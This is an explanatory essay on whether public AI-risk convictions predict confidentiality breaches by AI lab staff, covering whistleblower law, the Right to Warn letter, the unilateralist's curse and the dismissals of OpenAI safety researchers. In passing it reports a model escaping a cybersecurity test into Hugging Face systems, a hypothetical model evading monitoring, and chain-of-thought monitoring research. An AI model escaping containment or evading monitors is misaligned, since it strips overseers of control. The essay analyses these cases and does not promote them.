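# Do strong public convictions about AI risk predict confidentiality breaches at AI labs?

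## The two predictions and what counts as a breach

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep secret their models' weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which are needed to run a copy), their training methods, and the results of tests on unreleased systems. They also employ people who think AI could do catastrophic harm, and who often said so in print long before they were hired. Many of these people work on safety, looking for ways a model could be dangerous and ways to prevent it. There have already been disputes over how they handle confidential information. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company cited mishandled sensitive information and the three said it was punishing them for being outspoken, as Huo reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment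 to safety* (2026).

Suppose a lab wants someone to test its unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The best applicant has written for years, on a blog and in forums, that AI may kill everyone. The job gives access to test results, details of how the models work and the company's internal arguments about when to release them. Whoever takes the job becomes an insider, meaning someone with authorised access who could misuse it.

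The hiring manager might hear two predictions about this applicant. One is that the record shows a person of principle, who has stood by an unpopular view and will also keep a promise of confidentiality. The other is that it shows someone who will one day learn a secret that seems to matter more than the promise, and will then leak it or defy the employer for the cause.

Each prediction implies a comparison between employees who have such a record and people in similar jobs who do not. The risk ratio is the breach rate among those with the record divided by the rate among those without it. The first prediction is that this ratio is below 1, and the second is that it is above 1. If the ratio is close to 1, the essays don't help the manager predict who will commit a breach. The practical importance of any ratio depends on the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that commits a breach.

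### What the essays can and cannot show

The predictor is public safety conviction, meaning a public record of strong concern about severe harm from AI, such as essays, forum posts, signed letters or social media posts. Psychologists study moral conviction, a related but more inward attitude that a person holds as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. The two don't always go together. One writer may put the chance of catastrophe at 50% as a dispassionate forecast, while another puts it at 5% and regards AI development as a grave wrong.

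Strength of concern is also distinct from a person's stated views on rules, promises and employers. Two applicants might both give a 30% chance that AI kills everyone, but one has written that safety researchers must be scrupulous with company secrets, because a lab that cannot trust them will stop showing them anything, while the other has written that no contract binds when lives are at stake. A manager who looked only at the 30% would treat them alike. An applicant who has never mentioned extinction may believe that all scientific results belong to the public, which is a worrying view in someone with access to model weights.

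People who fear AI also differ in their opinions of their employer. Some join a lab because they think it is the most careful one in a reckless field, others because they hope to restrain it from inside. What someone has written about when promises lapse seems more relevant to whether they will keep secrets than their estimate of the probability of doom, although people do not always act as they write. If safety-minded employees did breach confidentiality more often, we still wouldn't know whether the cause was their fear of AI or the view of promises that some of them also hold.

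### Six things that people call leaking

An employee commits a confidentiality breach by passing on or mishandling information they have a valid duty to keep secret. "Leak" is a narrower term, meaning an unauthorised disclosure to the press, the public or another outside party. An engineer who copies restricted files to a personal account has committed a breach even if nobody else opens them. In everyday talk about AI labs, people use "leaking" for at least six kinds of conduct, only half of which are breaches.

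| What the employee does | Does a secret escape? | Confidentiality breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes secrets for gain | Yes | Yes, and usually a crime |
| Gives confidential material to the press | Yes | Yes |
| Shares it with outside safety researchers without approval | Yes | Yes, even with a good motive |
| Takes a concern to the board | No | No |
| Criticises the company in public, revealing no secret | No | No |
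| Refuses to sign an exit agreement | No | No |

Theft for gain is clearly a breach. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, stealing a trade secret can bring up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The ten-year offence requires that the thief intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. A researcher who gives a newspaper a worrying test result and wants nothing in return does not obviously meet those conditions. The employer may still have grounds to dismiss the researcher and sue, so the disclosure is also a breach, but it is a different kind of act from selling designs to a rival and probably has different causes.

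Sharing confidential information with outside safety researchers is harder to classify, because labs invite some of them in. An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests a lab's models or examines its safety practices, and an employee on a joint project may talk to one every week with full approval. Sharing becomes a breach when it goes beyond what the lab approved, but people can disagree in good faith about what the approval covered, especially if it was oral or the project has gradually changed.

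The board of directors, by contrast, is part of the company, so an employee who writes to it over a manager's head has sent nothing outside. Even if this infuriates the manager, it is a breach only if the company has barred even its directors from seeing that material.

Public criticism that reveals no secret should also be kept separate from breaches because counting it as one would make the prediction circular. People with public safety convictions, almost by definition, talk about AI risk in public, and quite possibly about their employer's part in it. Their convictions would therefore appear to predict breaches even if these people were no more likely than others to reveal secrets.

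The meaning of a refusal to sign an exit agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. An employee who tells a friend that an unreleased model easily passed its safety tests breaks a non-disclosure agreement but not a non-disparagement agreement, because the remark is praise. A former employee who writes that the company's published safety plan is weak breaks only a non-disparagement agreement, because the plan is already public.

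An employee who refuses to sign a new agreement on leaving is still bound by the earlier ones. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. His refusal was evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise the company, not that he wanted to disclose its secrets.

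A breach in the table counts as alleged when an employer says that someone broke confidentiality, and as established once there is an admission, a court finding or evidence that outsiders can examine. A dismissal alone shows only that the employer acted on the allegation.

### What the law protects

The word "valid" in the definition of a breach matters because some duties of secrecy can be overridden. Whistleblowing means reporting perceived wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the organisation, and it may or may not break a duty of confidence. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects even when it contains confidential material. The United States has no single whistleblower law that covers everyone, so an AI employee has to rely on several laws for protection.

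In 2016, Congress added an immunity to federal trade-secret law, at section 1833(b) of Title 18. It protects a person from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract governing confidential information. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees under the federal trade-secret statute from an employee who never received the notice.

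The phrase "violation of law" is a problem for an applicant who fears extinction, because they may sincerely believe that the lab is building something lethal and yet have no illegal act to report. Also, the immunity is from trade secret liability, and does not in itself stop an employer from firing anyone.

California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to use a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the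 company has violated the law's transparency rules. The law covers disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

California law also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an internal channel for anonymous reports of certain safety concerns. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

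The limits are tight. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The same hypothetical applicant, with the same essays, would probably qualify in a job testing dangerous abilities but probably not in one making training runs cheaper. In the second job, the applicant would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute to report violations of law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this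 way. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

Congress may also override SB 53 in whole or in part. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to do so.

Federal protection written for AI workers is still only a proposal. Six senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The sponsors said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Senators Grassley and Coons offered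 nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That bill was still unfinished in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the full House's version with one that only a Senate committee had approved.

The proposal would cover more people than SB 53. The U.S. Senate text covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. They could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members of Congress or responsible people inside the company.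 An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate what the change could mean with the case of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body.

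Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even the bill's definition leaves out staff of outside evaluators, because they work for their own organisation and not for the lab. They also want Congress to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The bill as introduced contains no such protection, so it would not protect an employee who went to a newspaper.

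The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law, as Transformer explains. The EU's AI Act adds protections specific to people who work with AI companies, and in November 2025 the EU launched a tool for them to report concerns securely.

### One memo, several recipients

Suppose the lab hired the applicant, who a year later reads an internal memo. According to the memo, an unreleased model evaded the company's monitoring, and managers kept using it even though the company had promised in its published safety framework to stop in such a case. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the memo is evidence of a possible legal violation as well as a danger.

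The researcher makes a protected disclosure by sending the memo in confidence to the California Attorney General, solely to report the violation. SB 53 forbids retaliation, and the federal immunity removes liability for any trade secrets in the memo. The immunity also covers showing the memo in confidence to a lawyer for the same purpose. Raising the violation with a manager who has access to such material discloses nothing outside the company.

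The researcher commits a breach by sending the same pages to a friend at an outside evaluator without approval, though the friend may understand them better than any official would. Sending them to a reporter is both a leak and a breach, even if every word is true and the motive is the same. If the researcher broke into a restricted folder to get the memo, there would be no immunity for the break-in, even if only the Attorney General ever received it.

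## Why conviction might raise the risk of a breach, and why it might lower it

The researcher who holds that memo could send it to the Attorney General, a friend or a newspaper, or could tell nobody. Fear of AI might lead the researcher to disclose the memo so that the public knows about the danger, or to keep it secret out of worry about who else would learn from it.

### When the stakes seem to outweigh the promise

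The most direct argument that conviction raises the risk of a breach has four premises. First, the company's work has a real chance of killing everyone. Second, disclosing a particular secret would reduce that chance. Third, no permitted route, such as a report to a regulator, would reduce it as much. Fourth, saving enough lives matters more than keeping a promise to an employer. Anyone who accepts all four should conclude that they ought to disclose the secret.

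Expected-value arithmetic can make the case for leaking look overwhelming. With a world population of roughly eight billion, a leak that cut the probability of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, and few people think a confidentiality clause is worth that many.

But the same arithmetic applies to any harm the leak does. Suppose the company reacts by shutting its safety researchers out of sensitive work, and this raises the probability of extinction by two in a million. On balance, the leak then causes 8,000 expected deaths. Because the stakes are so large, a tiny error in the leaker's estimate of either effect can change the expected death toll by thousands, and nobody can measure changes in probability this small.

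Public essays about AI risk also tend to support only the first premise. Psychologists come closer to testing the last premise than the others, in experiments on whether moral conviction weakens deference to authority.

Some people have defended the other premises in public. In online discussions of OpenAI's secrecy agreements, commenters proposed paying the legal costs of former employees who broke them. One thought helping someone break a private contract was much less serious than helping someone break an oath to protect classified information. Another replied that the money would do more good elsewhere. Forum writers have also cited the chance to blow the whistle as a reason for worried people to take jobs at labs. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post about companies that might hide a sudden acceleration in their AI research, advises insiders to work out in advance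 what they would need to see before acting, whom they would contact and what evidence would persuade that person. An employee who took this advice would have a plan for disclosure, though not necessarily for a breach, since the contact could be a regulator.

A different argument is that there may be no valid promise to break. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a lawyer argued that OpenAI's exit agreement was unenforceable because contract law generally does not let one side impose new terms on the other without warning. The lawyer was not licensed to practise in California and knew of the contracts only from press reports. Even if the argument was right, it would not have freed former employees from their earlier agreements.

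### The letter on a right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, set out its signatories' view of when lab employees should be free to disclose what they know. By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees, so nobody then working at OpenAI signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

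The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, they wrote, because those focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement would forbid criticism of the company over risk, and the company would not punish such criticism by holding back vested financial benefits.
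2. Current and former employees would have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They could also raise concerns openly, including with the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
4. The company would not retaliate against people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed".

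In the principle on publishing confidential information, the signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they said, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public. The condition about trade secrets is in the principle on open criticism, not in the one on publishing.

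One of them, Saunders, later explained how he understood the difference in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Confidential information was anything non-public, including trade secrets and internal discussions. He read the principle on publishing as covering all confidential information related to a concern. In his example, Eve, an employee of an imaginary AI company, reports a concern through the anonymous process, gets no answer by the 30-day deadline, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as she can. Saunders considers this acceptable, but not if she ignores the process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

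The letter can be read as a declaration of willingness to breach confidentiality or as a request for better channels. The first reading has some support, because the signatories thought that publishing confidential information could be right when no adequate process existed, and by their own account none did. But they were asking companies to agree to this, and an employee who discloses with the employer's agreement breaks no duty. They also revealed no secrets in the letter, which disappointed some readers. Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, complained that they had dwelt on legal protections at the expense of the dangers themselves, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) took its title from the missing details.

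The letter seems better read as a request for reporting channels, with a stated exception for when those channels fail. Signing it is therefore weak evidence that someone will leak, though it is decent evidence of when they would think a leak justified. How much this should worry an employer depends partly on the channels it provides. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy later in 2024, but Transformer says the policy offers few specific protections and notes that reports go through the company's legal team. Neither this policy nor California's SB 53 provides the independent organisation that the signatories wanted, so someone who reads the letter strictly could argue that employees are still free to go public.

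### Loyalty to people outside the company

Some breaches may come from social ties rather than a calculation about extinction. Many safety researchers belong to a community with its own forums, funders and friendships, and its members work at rival labs, outside evaluators and government bodies. A researcher who feels more loyal to these people than to the company, and trusts them to handle a secret sensibly, may tell a friend about a worrying test result without it ever reaching the press.

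Raymond Arnold, who moves in these circles, thinks people in general are careless about what a secret is. In *Can you keep this confidential?*, he admitted to having leaked at least one important piece of private information in the past few years, and wrote that he had almost never heard anyone else keep track of how much they leak. Answering questions after a talk on the subject, he said that by default he offers to try a little to stop a secret from spreading, so that each person who hears it tells fewer than one other on average, and that anyone who wants more is asking a favour. He was talking mainly about personal and professional gossip. A commenter who had spent more than 20 years at companies with formal agreements and training found business secrets easier to keep, because the harm from sharing them is usually easier to see.

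A weakness of the loyalty argument is that engineers who have no fear of AI also have friends, housemates and former colleagues at rival labs, and some of these engineers hope to work there next. Conviction would raise the risk only if loyalty to the safety community were stronger than these ordinary ties, or if its members talked more freely about work.

### The unilateralist's curse

A secret that twenty people know stays secret only if all twenty keep it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed groups in which any member can take a step alone, such as publishing a discovery, and every member wants only the common good. Each member estimates the step's value and takes it if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, so a harmful step goes ahead if even one person overrates it enough. This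 becomes more likely as the group grows, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

Let V be the true value of the step, N the number of people who could take it, and F(x) the probability that a person's error is below x. If the step is harmful, so that V is negative, the probability that somebody takes it is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose that publishing a test result would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person who has seen the result has a 16% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. If four people have seen it, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50%. With ten people, it is 82%.

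This model does not yet include conviction. Its members are equally public-spirited and their errors lean neither way, so chance alone determines who acts. To predict what alarmed employees will do, we have to add that alarm changes how they value disclosure. If one of the four tends to rate publication a full point higher than the others, that person's chance of publishing rises from 16% to 50%, about three times a colleague's, and the group's chance rises to 70%. But alarm could also lower the person's rating, if the secret would help others build what the person fears. A shift of a full point downwards reduces the person's chance of publishing to about 2%, a seventh of a colleague's. So the same employee, with the same fear, could have a risk ratio well above 1 for one secret and well below 1 for another.

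People who know about the curse can also correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would be less ready to act alone. They might share their reasoning first, require a higher estimate of the action's value, or defer to a vote or to an existing institution such as the law. In one version of the model, a group of four does best if each member acts only when their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. With the numbers above, this would cut the chance of a harmful publication from about 50% to 9%. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders similarly advises seeking broad and legitimate authority for high-risk decisions.

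Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and admit it is unclear whether their principle would have done good in the past. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to argue against them.

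### Reasons to guard secrets

The same fear could also lower the risk of a breach. Someone who expects AI to be catastrophic in the wrong hands has a personal reason to protect model weights, because a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. They also have a personal reason to protect a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen. A colleague who sees AI as an ordinary product has only the contract, the employer's interests and the fear of punishment as reasons to keep such material secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, had earlier sent its board a memo about what he saw as terrible cybersecurity, according to his account as summarized by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*.

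This reasoning applies only to secrets that are dangerous to share. A message in which managers agree to skip a safety test would be of no use to a terrorist, and an employee who fears AI may think the public urgently needs to see it. Saunders draws a similar distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information, but the two distinctions differ in cases such as a valuable training method that isn't especially hazardous or a hazardous test result with no commercial value.

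Employees who can speak freely may also have less need to leak. Platformer describes a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees run into internal obstacles and some then turn to a reporter or an open letter. If those obstacles drive people to disclose, an employee who can publish worries under their own name has less reason to pass documents to anyone. *Safety researchers should take public stance* argues for this kind of openness, and one commenter who opposes a pause or ban on AI development still wanted OpenAI employees to feel free to support one.

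But an essay can't replace a confidential document when that document is the evidence. Someone who has warned in general terms for years, and who keeps hearing that the warnings lack substance, may feel more pressure to produce proof. Public writing is a better outlet for people worried about the direction of the whole industry, which they can describe from public facts, than for people who have just seen something specific.

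### The known critic as a suspect

When a secret leaks, investigators are likely to look first at people with a known motive. A researcher who has publicly criticised the company can foresee this, and so has more reason than a quiet colleague to be careful. But someone who thinks the world is at stake may accept being fired, and Kokotajlo had already risked a fortune to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

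Suspicion also distorts the evidence. Suppose critics and other employees commit breaches at the same rate, but the company searches critics' messages more thoroughly and so catches twice the share of their breaches. Its records will show critics breaching twice as often. False allegations against critics would widen the gap.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, that removes such people in advance. In May 2027, the US government requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs or their access, the last group for fear that they might whistleblow. This only partly works, as a spy remains at the company and keeps sending its algorithmic secrets to Beijing until wiretaps expose him or her in August. In October,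 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that the company's newest AI may be working against it.

The scenario is meant as a prediction, not advice, and an invented story cannot show how often anyone leaks. It does show a practical difficulty with screening for conviction. Spies have every reason to hide strong opinions, so screening does not stop them from stealing. The company also still needs people to look for dangerous behaviour in its models, so someone will always have the kind of findings that whistleblowers disclose. FutureSearch, looking back at the scenario in 2026, compared the passage with the US Defense Secretary's decision that February to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk over limits the company refused to give up. That was a government acting against a whole company, which is quite different from a lab removing individual employees as potential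 whistleblowers.

### Keeping promises for the sake of the future

Some writers on AI safety have argued that people who care about consequences should be unusually careful with promises. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges actions by their results. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, he says that when he considers an action, he pretends that choosing it would cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to share a secret, he must therefore consider what would have happened if the person who told him had known in advance that he would share it. Often that person would never have told him, and he thinks this loss usually outweighs the gain from sharing.

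Applied to a lab, the rule implies that a leak has much larger downsides than it seems to. A safety researcher who is thinking of leaking one test result must count the loss of never having seen it, and of all the work that depended on such access. A low chance of being caught doesn't help much. Christiano argues that people who catch someone cheating will draw a conclusion about ten times as strong if the chance of detection was 5% rather than 50%. One secret leaker could make employers lose trust in many other safety researchers.

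Even so, Christiano's rule does not forbid every breach. He says that he does not always keep his word, and that he weighs a promise along with other drawbacks and benefits. The rule could even support disclosing evidence of recklessness. A company that knew its staff would expose reckless conduct might hide it from them, but it might also behave better.

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* argues that people may distrust someone who keeps promises only because it pays, and may more easily trust someone who thinks lying and betrayal are wrong. A side constraint is a rule that a person does not reconsider whenever the benefits of breaking it look large. Christiano later wrote that he had become more sympathetic to moral norms that are not based on consequences. The difference matters most to an employer in an emergency, when breaking a promise might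 have better consequences but someone with a side constraint would still keep it.

Arnold has a more practical reason to care about secrecy, as he wants others to be able to coordinate with him on complicated matters. He believes that many people who work on threats to human survival want the same. He also insists that good intentions are not enough, because keeping a secret takes skill and most people never check whether they have it. A principled employee might be more likely to let something slip at a party than a less principled one who has learned to think before speaking.

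### What each argument predicts

Each argument implies a different pattern of breaches.

| Argument | Who is likelier to breach | What gets out | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes outweigh promises | People who fear AI and think that promises give way | Evidence of danger or broken safety commitments | The press or public, once other routes fail |
| Loyalty to a community | People with close ties to outside safety researchers | Test results and plans | Friends and outside evaluators |
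| Unilateralist's curse | Whoever rates disclosure most highly | Any secret that many people know | Anyone who can make it public |
| Fear of misuse | People without safety conviction | Weights, training methods, hazardous findings | Rivals, foreign governments, criminals |
| Speaking as an outlet | People whose concerns the company has blocked | The concern they could not raise | Reporters |
| Critics as suspects | People with no public record | Any secret | Anyone |
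| Promise-keeping | People who have thought little about secrecy | Gossip and careless remarks | Friends and colleagues elsewhere |

Several of these arguments can be right at once. If the stakes argument and the argument from fear of misuse are both right, employees with public convictions about AI risk will leak evidence of danger more often than their colleagues and steal model weights less often. A single risk ratio for all breaches would not show these opposite effects, and might be close to 1.

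The arguments also need different tests. If a committed safety advocate sold weights to a rival, that would weaken the claim that fear of misuse makes people protect secrets. The stakes argument would be much weaker if people who had never written about AI risk leaked about safety just as often. If blocked concerns contribute to breaches, breaches should tend to follow internal complaints that the lab did not act on. If suspicion explains the pattern, known critics should face more allegations than their colleagues but no more established breaches.

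## Safety researchers dismissed over alleged breaches, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 and three more in October 2026 over alleged breaches of confidentiality. All five worked on safety or had done so earlier. For any of these cases to support the view that fear of AI makes people leak, the researcher must have expressed concern publicly before the dismissal, and the breach must have happened.

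### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

The 2024 dismissals became public when The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The report said it was not clear what the two had leaked. According to Silicon UK's summary of the report, OpenAI had conducted an internal investigation before firing them. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Hemmadi's request for comment (*OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, 2024).

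Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He had already raised concerns publicly in a 2023 essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which argued that far fewer people were working on the problem than outsiders assumed and that existing research was not on track, though he thought the problem was solvable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) He is better known for *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the race to build AGI, but he published it in June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him, so the company could not have treated it as a warning sign.

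Office politics was a second possible explanation for the dismissals from the start. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The dismissals were among the first staffing changes to become public after Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

Aschenbrenner gave his own version in a podcast interview in June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of people in leadership, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later the company had a major security incident,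 and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed leadership about security, leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

The incident that led directly to Aschenbrenner's dismissal came months later. He had written a document about preparedness, safety and security measures and shared it with outside researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a report on the later dismissals, gives the number of outside researchers as three. Aschenbrenner said that he had removed the sensitive information first and that such sharing was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He answered that the company had already disclosed this timeline by writing publicly that it wanted to solve alignment in four years.

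That answer is reasonable but not conclusive. A company that wants to solve alignment by about 2027 presumably thinks it may need the solution by then, so outsiders could guess that it was planning for AGI around the same date. Confirmation from an employee who has seen the plans would be stronger evidence than that guess. Still, it is hard to see what a rival could have done with the line about AGI planning, and if OpenAI had no other complaint about the document, this was weak grounds for calling someone a leaker.

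Aschenbrenner said the alleged breach was not the only reason OpenAI fired him. He recalled the company telling him that it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of his security memo to the board. If he is right, OpenAI would only have warned him over the minor allegation had it not been for the memo, which was not a breach.

He also said that a lawyer questioned him beforehand about his views on AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. Transformer notes that he was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The questions might have been an ordinary search for a motive, or they might mean that his opinions counted against him. In the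 second case, his convictions helped cause the dismissal whether or not he had breached anything.

Nearly all of this comes from Aschenbrenner, who had an obvious interest in how it sounded. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but in July 2024 a spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. The two accounts of the memo conflict, and no outsider can check either.

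Aschenbrenner admits that he sent a document to people outside OpenAI, but nobody has shown that it contained anything he had a valid duty to keep secret. He is also a poor example of someone who leaks to advance a cause, because he sent the document to researchers rather than reporters, and the complaint that got him into trouble was that OpenAI did too little to protect its secrets.

### Pavel Izmailov

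Very little is public about Izmailov. The Information reported that he was working on reasoning when OpenAI fired him and had earlier spent time on the safety team. He and Aschenbrenner both co-wrote the superalignment team's first paper, from December 2023, which tested whether a weak AI model could usefully supervise a stronger one. The researchers meant this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Someone could work on that problem because they think AI will probably kill everyone, or because they find it technically interesting.

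The 2024 reports of his firing mention no essay, petition or forum post in which he warned about AI. They also include no specific allegation against him and no reply. They establish only that one unnamed person told reporters he was fired for leaking. Listing him as a safety advocate who leaked would require assuming both the advocacy and the leak.

### Three researchers with safety careers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals the same day. The newspaper initially named none of them but later identified all three using anonymous sources (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). A week later, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which is the fullest account of their side.

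Most of the career details below come from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote themselves, so they chose what to include. Korbak wrote a doctoral thesis on using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to align language models, and then worked at Anthropic. Wang was an intern on OpenAI's policy research team in 2019, when she co-authored a report on trustworthy AI development. She later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. The July 2026 petition Pacing the Frontier made the term popular. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and studied whether AI models pursue goals that their developers did not intend.

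Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with people from across the industry. Two of them were its lead authors. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and monitorability is how well researchers can detect signs in it that the model is planning something it should not. The paper's subtitle calls the method a new and fragile opportunity, since later models might reason in ways that people cannot read.

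The three researchers' public record clearly shows safety work, but less clearly shows intense conviction. Nothing in it resembles a blog post predicting extinction. OpenAI's leaders also expressed the researchers' main worry. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, as saying publicly that monitorability is fragile and getting worse. A hiring manager who had read everything the three had published would have found that they agreed with the company about this problem in its own safety work.

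### What OpenAI alleged

In its first statement, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI accused the three of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

On 9 October, after the letter appeared, OpenAI posted a second statement saying it had parted ways with the three after a thorough investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and wrote that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute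 over AI risks*, 2026).

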